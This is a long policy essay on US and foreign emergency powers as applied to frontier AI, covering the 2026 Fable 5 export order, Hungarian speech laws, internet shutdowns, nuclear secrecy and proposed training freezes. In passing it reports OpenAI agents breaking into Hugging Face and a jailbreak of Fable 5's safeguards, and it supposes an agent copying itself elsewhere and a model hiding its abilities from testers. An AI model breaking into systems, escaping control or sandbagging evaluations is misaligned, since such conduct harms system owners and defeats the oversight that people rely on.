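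There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to hide what it can do, and a list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA would interest foreign governments. These reasons do not apply to the procedure, because a company can know how long a review lasts, who decides and how to appeal without learning anything about the tests.

Critics on both left and right say the result amounts to licensing. On the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration secretly naming one political party a trusted partner before an election and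 leaving out the other, though there is no evidence of anything like this.

Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a licensing regime, which would require permission for every release, and many models may have come out since without the government objecting. Kessler's remarks in July are stronger evidence. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. A process is not really voluntary when the official in charge of export controls presents those controls as the alternative. It may even be worse for a developer than a formal licence, which would come with published criteria and some right to challenge a refusal.

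### Fast, brief and reversed

Defenders of the June order can say that it did what an emergency measure should. The government acted after the models had been public for two full days, before anyone was known to have done harm with the jailbreak. The department lifted the restriction after eighteen days, once Anthropic had fixed the defect. The order looks very different from Orban's state of danger and the emergencies over Iran. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

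The government did act quickly in June, and no government responded nearly as fast in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials were fast in June because Amazon's researchers had found the problem, somebody had told the government about it, and officials knew which company to write to. It is less clear that they needed to act within hours. If Anthropic is right that older models could do the same things, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. But if Sacks is right that the company had refused to act, waiting over the weekend for a technical review would have left the jailbreak open for two or three more days.

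The order was also a poor match for the danger. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and the letter would have let the American keep using it. He lost access only because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners. A company with better identity checks could have complied while keeping the flawed model available to more than 300 million people. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders in Project Glasswing, although the Amazon report was about the safeguards on Fable 5.

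The letter set no limit on how long the order could last. The order ended after eighteen days because the two sides reached an agreement, and both had reasons to hurry. Anthropic was losing business, and Rozenshtein suggests the government could see that a long ban on a leading model would shake confidence in the American AI industry. The senators reported that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, though they did not show that the suspension was the cause.

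Some people suspected that the order was another move against a company the administration disliked. The Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. The government also reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. The request to OpenAI two weeks later, which held back a competitor's model over a similar worry, counts against this suspicion. But Anthropic was threatened with prosecution while OpenAI only received a request, and without published criteria nobody can check whether there was a technical reason for the difference.

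The government reversed the order once the defect was fixed, but Anthropic's commitments on future models remained in place. Anthropic had the resources to meet them, the staff to train a new classifier in under three weeks, and the contacts to talk to officials every day. A small developer might have needed months, with its only product offline and no deadline for the department to review the case again.

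## Emergency control of information

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its users noticed at once. Within days, cybersecurity experts were publicly arguing that the government had made a mistake, which they could do because they had used the model and knew what it did. An order restricting an AI system doesn't take away that knowledge, but an order that punishes speech, closes a network or keeps research secret can deprive people of the facts they need to judge whether there is an emergency at all. Officials then take longer to discover their mistakes, and may never have to answer for it if they lied.

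### False statements and slow answers in Hungary

Hungary's Authorisation Act of March 2020 added a new speech offence to the Criminal Code's section on scaremongering. During a state of danger or another emergency regime, anyone who publicly spread a false statement, or a distorted version of a true one, in a way likely to obstruct the official response could go to prison for one to five years. The older offence, which covered statements likely to cause unrest, carried at most three years. The new offence had no end date, so it applied again whenever the government declared an emergency.

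Someone who often spoke on public affairs challenged the offence within weeks. The Hungarian Constitutional Court's *Decision 15/2020 (VII. 8.) AB* (2020) summarises the complaint, which argued that experts still disagreed about face masks, so a person who confidently took either side might later turn out to be wrong and face prosecution. It added that a mayor who learned of a local outbreak might hesitate to warn residents. The complainant accepted that a government has to prevent panic, but argued that it most needs criticism during a crisis, because nobody yet knows the best response. The justice minister replied that the offence covered only deliberate falsehoods that directly endangered a specific measure.

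The Court kept the offence but narrowed it. A court may convict only if the statement could have obstructed the response and the speaker either should have known at the time that it was false or had personally distorted it. This protects people who make an honest mistake about masks, at least once the case reaches a judge.

It did less about the police. The prosecutor general told the Court about ten cases under the new offence. Police had rejected one report and dropped one case, seven investigations were still open, and one had led to an indictment, so there were no convictions yet. In two cases, police had treated people as suspects for posting criticism and political opinions on Facebook, and prosecutors had to step in. Human Rights Watch reports 134 criminal investigations by July 2020, most of them over critical comments on social media. Its figure is probably higher because it includes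 the older offence.

Hungary's law against scaremongering had most of its effect before any trial. Freedom House, an American group that rates countries' freedoms, reports that police used the penalties to detain ordinary internet users who had criticised the government. One was an opposition party member who had posted about the policy of clearing hospital beds. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union published a factsheet, *How not to commit “scaremongering”?*, to reassure people that true facts and opinions were still legal. Other countries passed similar laws. Courthouse News' *More Countries Pass ‘Fake News’ Laws in Pandemic Era* cites a count of 16 countries with new laws against misinformation about the virus.

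The government also made it harder to get information from officials. Journalists had to email their questions for the daily online briefings, and according to Human Rights Watch the government mostly ignored those from critical outlets. Public authorities normally had 15 days to answer a request for records and could take another 15. A May 2020 decree gave them 45 days, plus another 45, if a quicker answer would endanger their emergency work. The longer deadline lapsed when the first state of danger ended in June, and the government restored it in November. In 2021 the Constitutional Court upheld it but required authorities to explain why a prompt answer would hinder their emergency work.

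Hospital managers in a pandemic do have more urgent work than answering journalists. But a ninety-day wait is almost as long as the first state of danger, so figures on hospital beds could arrive too late to affect decisions.

A similar offence would cause problems in a dispute about a dangerous AI model. In June 2026, the experts who signed the letter about Fable 5 contradicted the government on a question of fact and wanted it to lift a security measure. If such an offence had applied, they would very likely have escaped conviction under the Hungarian Court's reading, but police might still have come to their homes.

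### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close communications facilities or hand them to a government department. The president can use this power over radio after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or any "other national emergency". Congress extended the power to wire communications in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor, but only if the president proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States. In both cases, the president alone judges whether national security requires using the power.

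Most internet traffic runs through cables, so the stricter trigger would usually apply. No president has used section 706 against the internet. In 2010, critics said a cybersecurity bill would create an internet "kill switch." The senators who proposed the bill replied that section 706 already gave the president broader power.

The section probably does not cover the computers in a data centre. The act defines wire communication to include the "instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" incidental to a transmission, which easily covers routers and fibre links. A president's lawyers could argue that a server answering a user's question is also covered, as part of the service. The owner would reply that the server's main purpose is to compute and that sending the answer is incidental to it. That reply is strongest for a training run, which may exchange very little data with the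 outside world.

The radio power is even less useful to the president. It covers devices that emit radio waves, as every computer does, but only if they could serve as a navigational aid from more than five miles away. Congress wrote that condition in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers would follow radio signals to American cities.

If the wire power did apply, closing the cables would cut a chatbot off from its users and might trap an agent trying to copy itself elsewhere. It would not stop a training run, because the machines would still have electricity. It could also cut off every other customer in the building, perhaps including a news site or the researchers trying to work out what the agent was doing.

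The requirement of a war or threat of war limits the president if an American company simply loses control of its own model. It limits him much less if officials can link the danger to a hostile state, because judges rarely question a president's view of a military threat. The wire power ends six months after the war or threat does. The act also lets Congress end it sooner by concurrent resolution, but *Chadha* almost certainly made that provision useless.

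### Published shutdown orders in India

India has much more experience with shutting down networks. In August 2019 its government revoked the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir and cut off the region's phones and internet. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, told the Supreme Court that the shutdown had stopped her paper from publishing in Srinagar. The government cited terrorism and incitement as its reasons. It gave the judges only a sample of its orders and said producing all of them would be difficult.

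On 10 January 2020, India's Supreme Court ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet. It required governments to publish their internet shutdown orders so that people can challenge them. The orders must be proportionate and cannot last indefinitely, and a committee must review them at least every seven working days.

The judges told officials to review their own orders but did not restore Kashmir's internet access. The region got high-speed mobile internet back only in February 2021, eighteen months after losing it. The review committees consist of senior civil servants, so the executive was in effect checking itself.

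Later practice followed the ruling only in part. In November 2020 the central government capped each shutdown order at 15 days, but officials can issue another when one runs out. In 2023 the state of Manipur, where ethnic violence had broken out, kept mobile internet off for most of seven months with orders that each lasted about five days. States did worse at publishing their orders. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, reported in 2023 that 18 of India's 28 states had shut down the internet at least once in the previous three years, and that 11 of them had not published their orders. A parliamentary committee had found in 2021 that the responsible ministries didn't keep a record of shutdowns. The campaign group Access Now counted 116 shutdowns in India in 2023 and 84 in 2024.

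The duty to publish orders still matters where challengers can obtain them. In March 2022 the Calcutta High Court suspended a shutdown that West Bengal had imposed during school examinations. A judge could see from the order how little justification the state had given for cutting off whole districts. Bhasin's own petition shows a harder problem, which is that a newspaper can hardly report on a shutdown that has cut its own connection.

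### The hydrogen-bomb article

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, was preparing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had pieced the design together from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy mainly kept the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons. The magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were secret and went to court when the editors refused to remove them.

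Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the article on 9 March and issued an injunction on 26 March. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a bomb requires industrial capacity, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build one faster. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but that wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He chose to risk the first mistake because he thought a later court could correct it.

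The government filed much of its evidence in secret. The magazine's lawyers could see it only if they agreed not to discuss it with their clients, so the editors could not help them answer it. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports with detailed weapons information on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The government had declassified them by mistake. Over the summer Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, wrote his own account of the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

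The injunction lasted about six months, and no appeals court ruled on it. It failed mainly because people outside the government could reach the same facts independently, which also made the government's claim testable. If the reports had not been on a public shelf, Warren would have had to rely almost entirely on the government's own experts to judge how secret the design was.

### What restricted data would mean for AI

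The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of enriched uranium or plutonium, and the use of these materials to generate energy, unless officials have declassified it. The government reads the act to mean that this information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if no official has classified it and the person never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

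If an AI model worked out part of a warhead design from published physics, its answer would be restricted data under this reading of the Atomic Energy Act. The act does not cover research on AI itself, so Congress would have to pass a new law to restrict that research. Mark and Scher consider the act a reasonable precedent for such a law, arguing that chips will be comparable to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

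Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to be a serious obstacle to a law that stops researchers from publishing. Such a ban would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher think a court would protect academic research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. They point to Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to share an encryption program he wrote as an academic project in the 1990s. A district court agreed with him that the program was speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court and set no binding precedent.

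The test suits a bomb design better than most AI research. A paper that makes training ten per cent cheaper causes no immediate harm, so the government could not satisfy the test for it, even though twenty such papers together could put a dangerous model within reach of a small group. A born-secret rule would remove the need to judge each paper, but it would have to cover the whole field. Someone who found a better training method on a home computer would hold a state secret, possibly without knowing it. A foreign employee of an American laboratory who found one would too, and might then have no right to read their own work.

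Model weights are a better candidate for secrecy than research findings. Morland's readers would still have needed plutonium and factories to build a bomb, whereas a model's weights are the finished product. Companies already guard their weights. Mark and Scher treat limits on releasing a model as a licensing matter, which courts are more willing to allow if the procedure is fair. Keeping weights secret also withholds less knowledge from the public, because outsiders can test a model through the developer's interface without holding a copy, but cannot test a research finding they haven't seen.

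### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. No known law or order required the companies to take any of these steps.

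The decision to withhold the findings was voluntary, but Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's pause began in October. The NSA is now considering rules that would require security clearances for such sensitive work and let the agency see significant results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

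OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks the government is right to make these decisions because encryption is a special case. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the cooperation smart and proactive. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He writes that the arrangement is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". Neither this arrangement nor the framework that the administration finished in August has published rules that outsiders can examine.

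The government's first public warning came on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" on the same day that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. Both statements can be true, since a weakness that is harmless this year may be serious in five, and replacing encryption is slow. But outsiders could not check how serious the discoveries were, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged.

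In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Soghoian (2026) complains that the public has to work from "breadcrumbs". He understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to the most important event of their careers if they talk. The most useful technical information came from the NSA. Many cryptographers distrust the agency because it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so a first look at every new attack would help it eavesdrop as well as defend.

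In the same week, by contrast, Anthropic made a discovery public. The papers it published on 30 November included a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and independent cryptographers who read them concluded that the attack was not practical. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, had described attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Publication let outsiders judge for themselves how worried to be. However, none of these attacks affected systems in use, and the December findings do, which is a fair reason to treat those findings differently.

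### When a finding is too dangerous to publish

The best historical case for secrecy comes from physicists rather than governments. In February 1940 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who feared a German atomic bomb, began withholding his results from publication, and others followed. Mark and Scher recount that the most important withheld paper showed that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong, a mistake that publication of the paper might have corrected. They turned instead to heavy water, which they could never obtain enough of.

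The case for withholding the December findings is similar. A flaw in the mathematics has no quick patch, and every affected system has to switch to a different kind of encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, and many hospitals and small companies will surely take longer. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, reports cryptographer Nick Sullivan's view that temporary secrecy can give defenders time even if other researchers may be able to repeat the work.

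Bruce Schneier, another cryptographer, argues for open disclosure in the same report because he thinks other people will soon reproduce the results, if they have not already, using AI tools that have no such restrictions. Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's plan would fail because foreign companies would continue the research. One of Reuters' sources noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and Anthropic's pause had already lasted nearly two months. Secrecy would probably not last long, because the NSA would have to hold back everyone in the world with a capable model, rather than the small circle of physicists Szilard had to persuade.

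Sullivan's argument supports a delay with an end date. People who find ordinary software flaws commonly give the maker 90 days before they publish. The December findings would need longer, but the companies' own 2027 deadline would be a natural date for deciding what to release. A pause on the research is harder to defend on these grounds, because it also delays the discovery of weaknesses defenders need to know about.

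The companies could also offer some evidence without revealing the method. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, explains that a complete attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can check whether it recovers a key. An independent cryptographer could therefore create a test key and ask the laboratory to break it. This test would not work for an attack that only somewhat reduces the computation needed to break a code, because running it to the end would still be infeasible. Experts would have to read the mathematical proof, and even if a computer had checked it, a person would need to confirm that the theorem matches the intended claim. Some experts have apparently seen the December findings already, but nobody has announced when they may speak about them.

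## Whether an AI emergency could justify broad executive control

On 2 December 2026, three days before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptography findings, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the Senate that AI is a national emergency. The speech had no legal effect because only the president can declare a national emergency, as Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law and was not asking President Trump to declare an emergency.

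### What Sanders, Amodei and Sacks want

Sanders wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. The bill has been stuck in a Senate committee since September, and Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Under the bill, as he and Casar summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, and work on other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had rules for reviewing models. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

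The bill relies on no emergency power, but it would give the executive more control over AI than any American measure so far. The pause would last until the agency finished its rules, so a president could prolong it by delaying them or end it early by rushing them. The bill's loose definition of superintelligence also covers a system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and officials could argue that some current models already do. Sanders's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public, so Congress would control when the ban ended.

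Anthropic's Dario Amodei is also asking Congress for a permanent law, but a narrower one. The plan, as Parekh (2026) summarises it in *AI*, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The government or licensed third parties would test their models and could block both releases and internal training. Companies could not train models past certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security. They would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.

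In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But his proposal goes further than Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which supported letting the government block a dangerous model's deployment and warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Power over training is harder to use well than power over deployment, because officials would have to judge a model before anyone could test the finished version.

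White House adviser David Sacks wants no new power. In September he said that safety was up to the developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). He has since called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports. The phrase describes a regulator that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control.

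Sacks has a point. Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival that had none. Karpf (2026), who is no ally of Sacks, also notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei wants to slow a race his company is winning. But the rules would spare smaller competitors, and Anthropic has already put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

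Sacks's position would also leave the executive with a good deal of power. Without a new law, officials would still have the export controls he defended in June, as well as IEEPA and the Defense Production Act. None of these laws specifies what an AI developer must have done wrong before the government can act against it.

### Emergency powers before an emergency

Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make emergency powers normal for state and federal officials before any emergency has occurred. The June order against Anthropic is good evidence for this, since nobody was known to have done harm with the jailbreak. The orders that kept coal plants open are also good evidence, since they were based partly on forecasts about data centres. Sanders's speech is weaker evidence because he used the language of emergency to ask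 for ordinary legislation.

Frazier does not deny that a real AI emergency could happen. He studied how state governments could keep working after one in a 2024 law review article, *In Event of an (AI) Emergency*.

Governments can also be right to act before any harm occurs. A governor who evacuates a coast ahead of a hurricane is using emergency powers properly, even if the storm misses. But hurricane forecasts are public, and within days everyone knows whether the storm came. A forecast that AI will soon escape human control might stay unresolved for years. If nothing happened, officials could say that their emergency measures had prevented it, and that claim would be hard to disprove.

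Rozenshtein also thinks the threat from AI would last so long that an emergency would have no natural end. He is right that earlier crises ended, but the legal powers often outlasted them, as they did after Roosevelt's banking crisis and Carter's hostage crisis. AI would therefore worsen an old problem by removing the best argument for ending an emergency, which is that the danger has passed.

More recently, Rozenshtein has worried that the president's own AI systems might soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency. He borrows the term "double black box" from the law professor Ashley Deeks. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its designers cannot fully explain, and the outer box is national security secrecy. A judge who asked why the president had declared an emergency might learn only that a classified system had rated the danger as high, and the officials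 presenting the case might know little more.

A president could reasonably use AI to look for attacks, since no human staff could read all the data. This becomes a problem when the system's rating replaces evidence that people can check. METR could correct for its unreliable AI assistants because its investigators could read the OpenAI transcripts themselves.

If a danger is permanent, though, it does not fit the idea of an emergency well. Legislatures deal with permanent dangers, such as epidemics and bank failures, through ordinary law. Emergency powers make more sense for a particular incident, such as a single attack on the power grid, even when more are likely to follow.

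### Using emergency powers for good, or breaking the law openly

The law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos defend a more ambitious use of emergency powers in their article *Emergency Powers for Good*. They accept that governments have often abused these powers, but argue that they are sometimes the only workable way to pass long-overdue reforms. During recent crises, for example, the European Union used emergency powers to roughly double its budget and speed up its climate policy.

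Chachko and Linos still require a severe crisis and a clear procedure, with a declaration and time limits. But they replace the usual test of whether a measure is necessary and proportionate with a test of whether it has broad consensus. They consider this easier to judge, because it depends on whether leading members of the opposition support the measure when it is introduced. Trump's border wall fails their test, while President George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes because the Democratic leaders in Congress and president-elect Barack Obama supported it.

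In *Unlawful Actions for Good*, Schmidt and Kimbrell object that many Republicans opposed the car rescue and that the Senate had already voted down a bill for it. They also argue that a crisis itself creates consensus, because frightened people rally behind the president and critics fear looking disloyal. That consensus may then fade while the reform stays. Schmidt and Kimbrell work for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns against emergency powers, but their objection does not depend on their politics.

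An AI measure could easily pass the consensus test. If Trump halted all advanced training, Sanders and other Democrats would probably support him. Much of the public might too, since 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to a poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026). Yet Congress has left Sanders's bill in committee, and people can agree that AI is moving too fast without agreeing that one man should decide when training may resume.

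The law professor Oren Gross takes almost the opposite view. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argued that officials may have to break the law in an extreme crisis, but that they must openly admit it and let the public, usually through the legislature, approve what they did or hold them responsible. Gross prefers this to stretching the law to cover the emergency measure, because the broader interpretation remains after the emergency ends. Justice Robert Jackson had the same fear in 1944, when the Supreme Court accepted an order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and wrote that the principle behind such a ruling "lies about like a loaded weapon".

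Abraham Lincoln came close to following Gross's model. In spring 1861, while Congress was away, he enlarged the army and spent money without authorisation. In July he told Congress that he had taken these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", believing it would approve them. Congress approved his military orders in August.

Applied to AI, this would mean that a president who halted a training run would say that he had no clear authority, explain the danger and ask Congress for a vote. He would not claim that IEEPA obviously allowed the halt because the company had a customer in Germany, so the statute would keep its ordinary meaning for the next president.

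Gross's approach is weak because it relies on officials fearing the consequences. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for their official acts, and a president can pardon the subordinates who carried out the order. Congress could still impeach a president, but it has never removed one through impeachment. A majority that approved of the policy might also ratify the illegal act without much thought, as Schmidt and Kimbrell would expect in a crisis.

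### The tests in Article 4

International law sets a stricter standard. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that the United States ratified in 1992, lets a government suspend some rights during an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government may do so only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it must tell the other parties to the treaty which rights it has suspended and why. Some rights, including freedom from torture and freedom of thought, can never be suspended.

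The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said in 2001 that emergency measures under Article 4 must be temporary and aim to restore normal conditions. The government must justify each measure separately, including how long it lasts, where it applies and what it covers, so a real emergency does not justify everything a government does during it. The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts drafted in 1984, add that the danger must be actual or imminent.

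An AI company could not directly enforce these tests in an American court, because when the United States ratified the Covenant, it declared that the articles on rights could not be enforced in its courts without further legislation. The Covenant also protects individuals rather than companies and contains no general right to property, so a government could freeze a laboratory's chips without suspending any Covenant right. Restricting publication is different, because Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. It is still sensible to ask whether any emergency order is necessary, proportionate and limited in duration, and the answers differ considerably between measures.

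### Suspending one model

If testers found that a newly released model would help anyone design a highly contagious virus on request, and that no other available model could do this, suspending it would be easy to justify. The threat would be grave enough, and the order would remove it while withdrawing only one product among several. The order would also have a natural end, when new safeguards passed the tests that the old ones had failed.

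The case for the June order was weaker. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order prevented little, and sending the risky requests to a weaker model was a narrower remedy. No public evidence showed that the jailbreak threatened the life of the nation. A government can still act against lesser dangers under ordinary law, as regulators do when they recall cars with faulty brakes.

Destroying a model is harder to justify than suspending it, because destruction cannot be undone. Storing the weights securely usually gives the same protection and lets someone correct a mistake later. An official would need a further reason to delete them, such as evidence that someone was about to steal them.

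### Freezing all large training runs

A freeze on training would cover models that do not exist yet, so the evidence for it would mostly be forecasts. It would stop careful and careless laboratories alike. An obvious alternative, from Amodei's plan, is to block only the runs that fail a safety test. A general freeze is strictly necessary only if officials have good reason to think that some run is dangerous but cannot tell which.

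An AI emergency could justify broad executive control. Several laboratories might be using similar methods when one of them finds that its new model has been hiding its abilities from testers. A freeze of a few weeks would give the others time to check their own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, passing a safety test would prove less than he hopes, and the case for stopping everyone would be stronger.

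A freeze also has to work to count as necessary. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that limits on American companies would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. Josefely argues that a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work. Both arguments are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how long the freeze lasts. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A six-week freeze would leave most of that lead intact, while a year-long freeze could use it all up. To continue past that point, officials would need an agreement with China, which no domestic emergency power can supply.

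The length of the freeze is another problem. A short one achieves little unless the laboratories use the time to make their models safer. During a long one, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding cheaper training methods, so the first training run afterwards could be a bigger jump in capability than the one officials stopped. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting AI and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. He prefers to adjust the speed of development as security and public institutions catch up, though he concedes that nobody has yet worked out how.

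Above all, it is unclear what would end a freeze on training large models. The suspension of a single model can end when that model passes a test, but there is no test for whether training large models in general is safe. If the reason for the freeze is that AI has become too powerful, that reason will still hold next year. A president could defend a freeze of several weeks as preserving the status quo until Congress voted, much as Chief Justice Vinson defended Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Once Congress has had a fair chance to vote, that defence no longer applies, and a president who continued the freeze would be making permanent policy alone.

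### Restricting the publication of research

The best argument for restricting publication is that publishing cannot be undone, which persuaded Judge Warren in the hydrogen-bomb case. The argument is strong for a working attack on encryption that hospitals still use, or for a method that reliably removes the safeguards from every major model.

Even then, the government may not need emergency powers. Article 19 already permits restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for national security. The Human Rights Committee expects governments to use these ordinary limits rather than suspend a right when the limits are enough. An order withholding a single result for six months, subject to court review, might meet Article 19's requirements.

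A general ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because most papers create no imminent danger. It would also stop work on making models safer and finding their faults, which a government in an AI emergency would badly need. Officials could exempt safety research, but it is hard to separate from research that could cause harm. A paper that explains how a model deceived its testers helps people design tests, but it could also help someone defeat them.

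A ban on publication could also prolong the emergency. If the government only suspended a model or froze training, independent researchers could still publish evidence that the danger was smaller than officials believed. A publication ban would keep that evidence from the public.

### The reply that narrow measures come too late

People who take the worst dangers seriously will object that an order suspending a single model could come too late. Officials must first know which model is dangerous, and a model might become dangerous during training or while only its developer is using it, before any outsider has tested it. By the time the evidence was good enough for a narrow order, copies might be running on machines that nobody could find. Sanders told the Senate that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares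 National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Amodei has admitted that the modest measures that Anthropic and others long supported, such as transparency laws, "are not enough".

Narrow measures can indeed fail, but a broad emergency order has much the same problem, because a president also has to know when to freeze all training. If good evidence about one model arrives too late, good evidence for stopping every model is unlikely to arrive sooner. The president could act on suspicion instead, but a president could suspect on any day that some laboratory is building something dangerous, so suspicion would justify a freeze at any time.

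The size of a possible harm does not determine who should hold emergency power or for how long. Some people would accept broad executive control because human extinction would be worse than any abuse of power, but the same reasoning would support anything from a three-week freeze to permanent rule by decree. Broad control can also be hard to reverse, and if a president misjudged the danger, there might no longer be anyone able to correct him.

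Congress can also act quickly. It authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2008 it passed a $700 billion bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury asked for one. Neither is a good model for AI law, because presidents were still relying on the 2001 authorisation more than twenty years later, and Bush used bank rescue money for the car companies. Leicht expects something similar with AI, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version of pacing unless someone designs a better one first.

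So the danger of acting too late is mainly a reason to pass a law early. Congress could authorise a short freeze in advance and specify what evidence would permit one. The president could then act quickly without being left to define the emergency. The power to block training that Amodei proposes is closer to this than Sanders's pause, because it would depend on test results.

Congress may not pass anything in time, because Trump could veto whatever the new Democratic majority sends him or a sudden danger might arrive first. If a president then had convincing evidence of the danger but no clear authority to act, Gross's approach would be better than a strained reading of IEEPA. The president could ask the laboratories to stop for a few weeks, order them to if they refused, admit that the order might be unlawful and call Congress into session the same day. A judge might block the order, and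 a company might ignore it. But the heads of several leading laboratories have publicly supported slowing down, so a president who showed them the evidence might not need to compel them.

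## Which limits on emergency powers work in practice

A law authorising a short freeze on AI training would need limits that still work after a president starts using it. Hungary and the United States both had time limits, legislative votes and courts, but their governments still kept emergencies going for years. Researchers have compared many more countries, and in some, a court or parliament stopped an emergency measure within days or hours.

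### Emergencies and democratic decline

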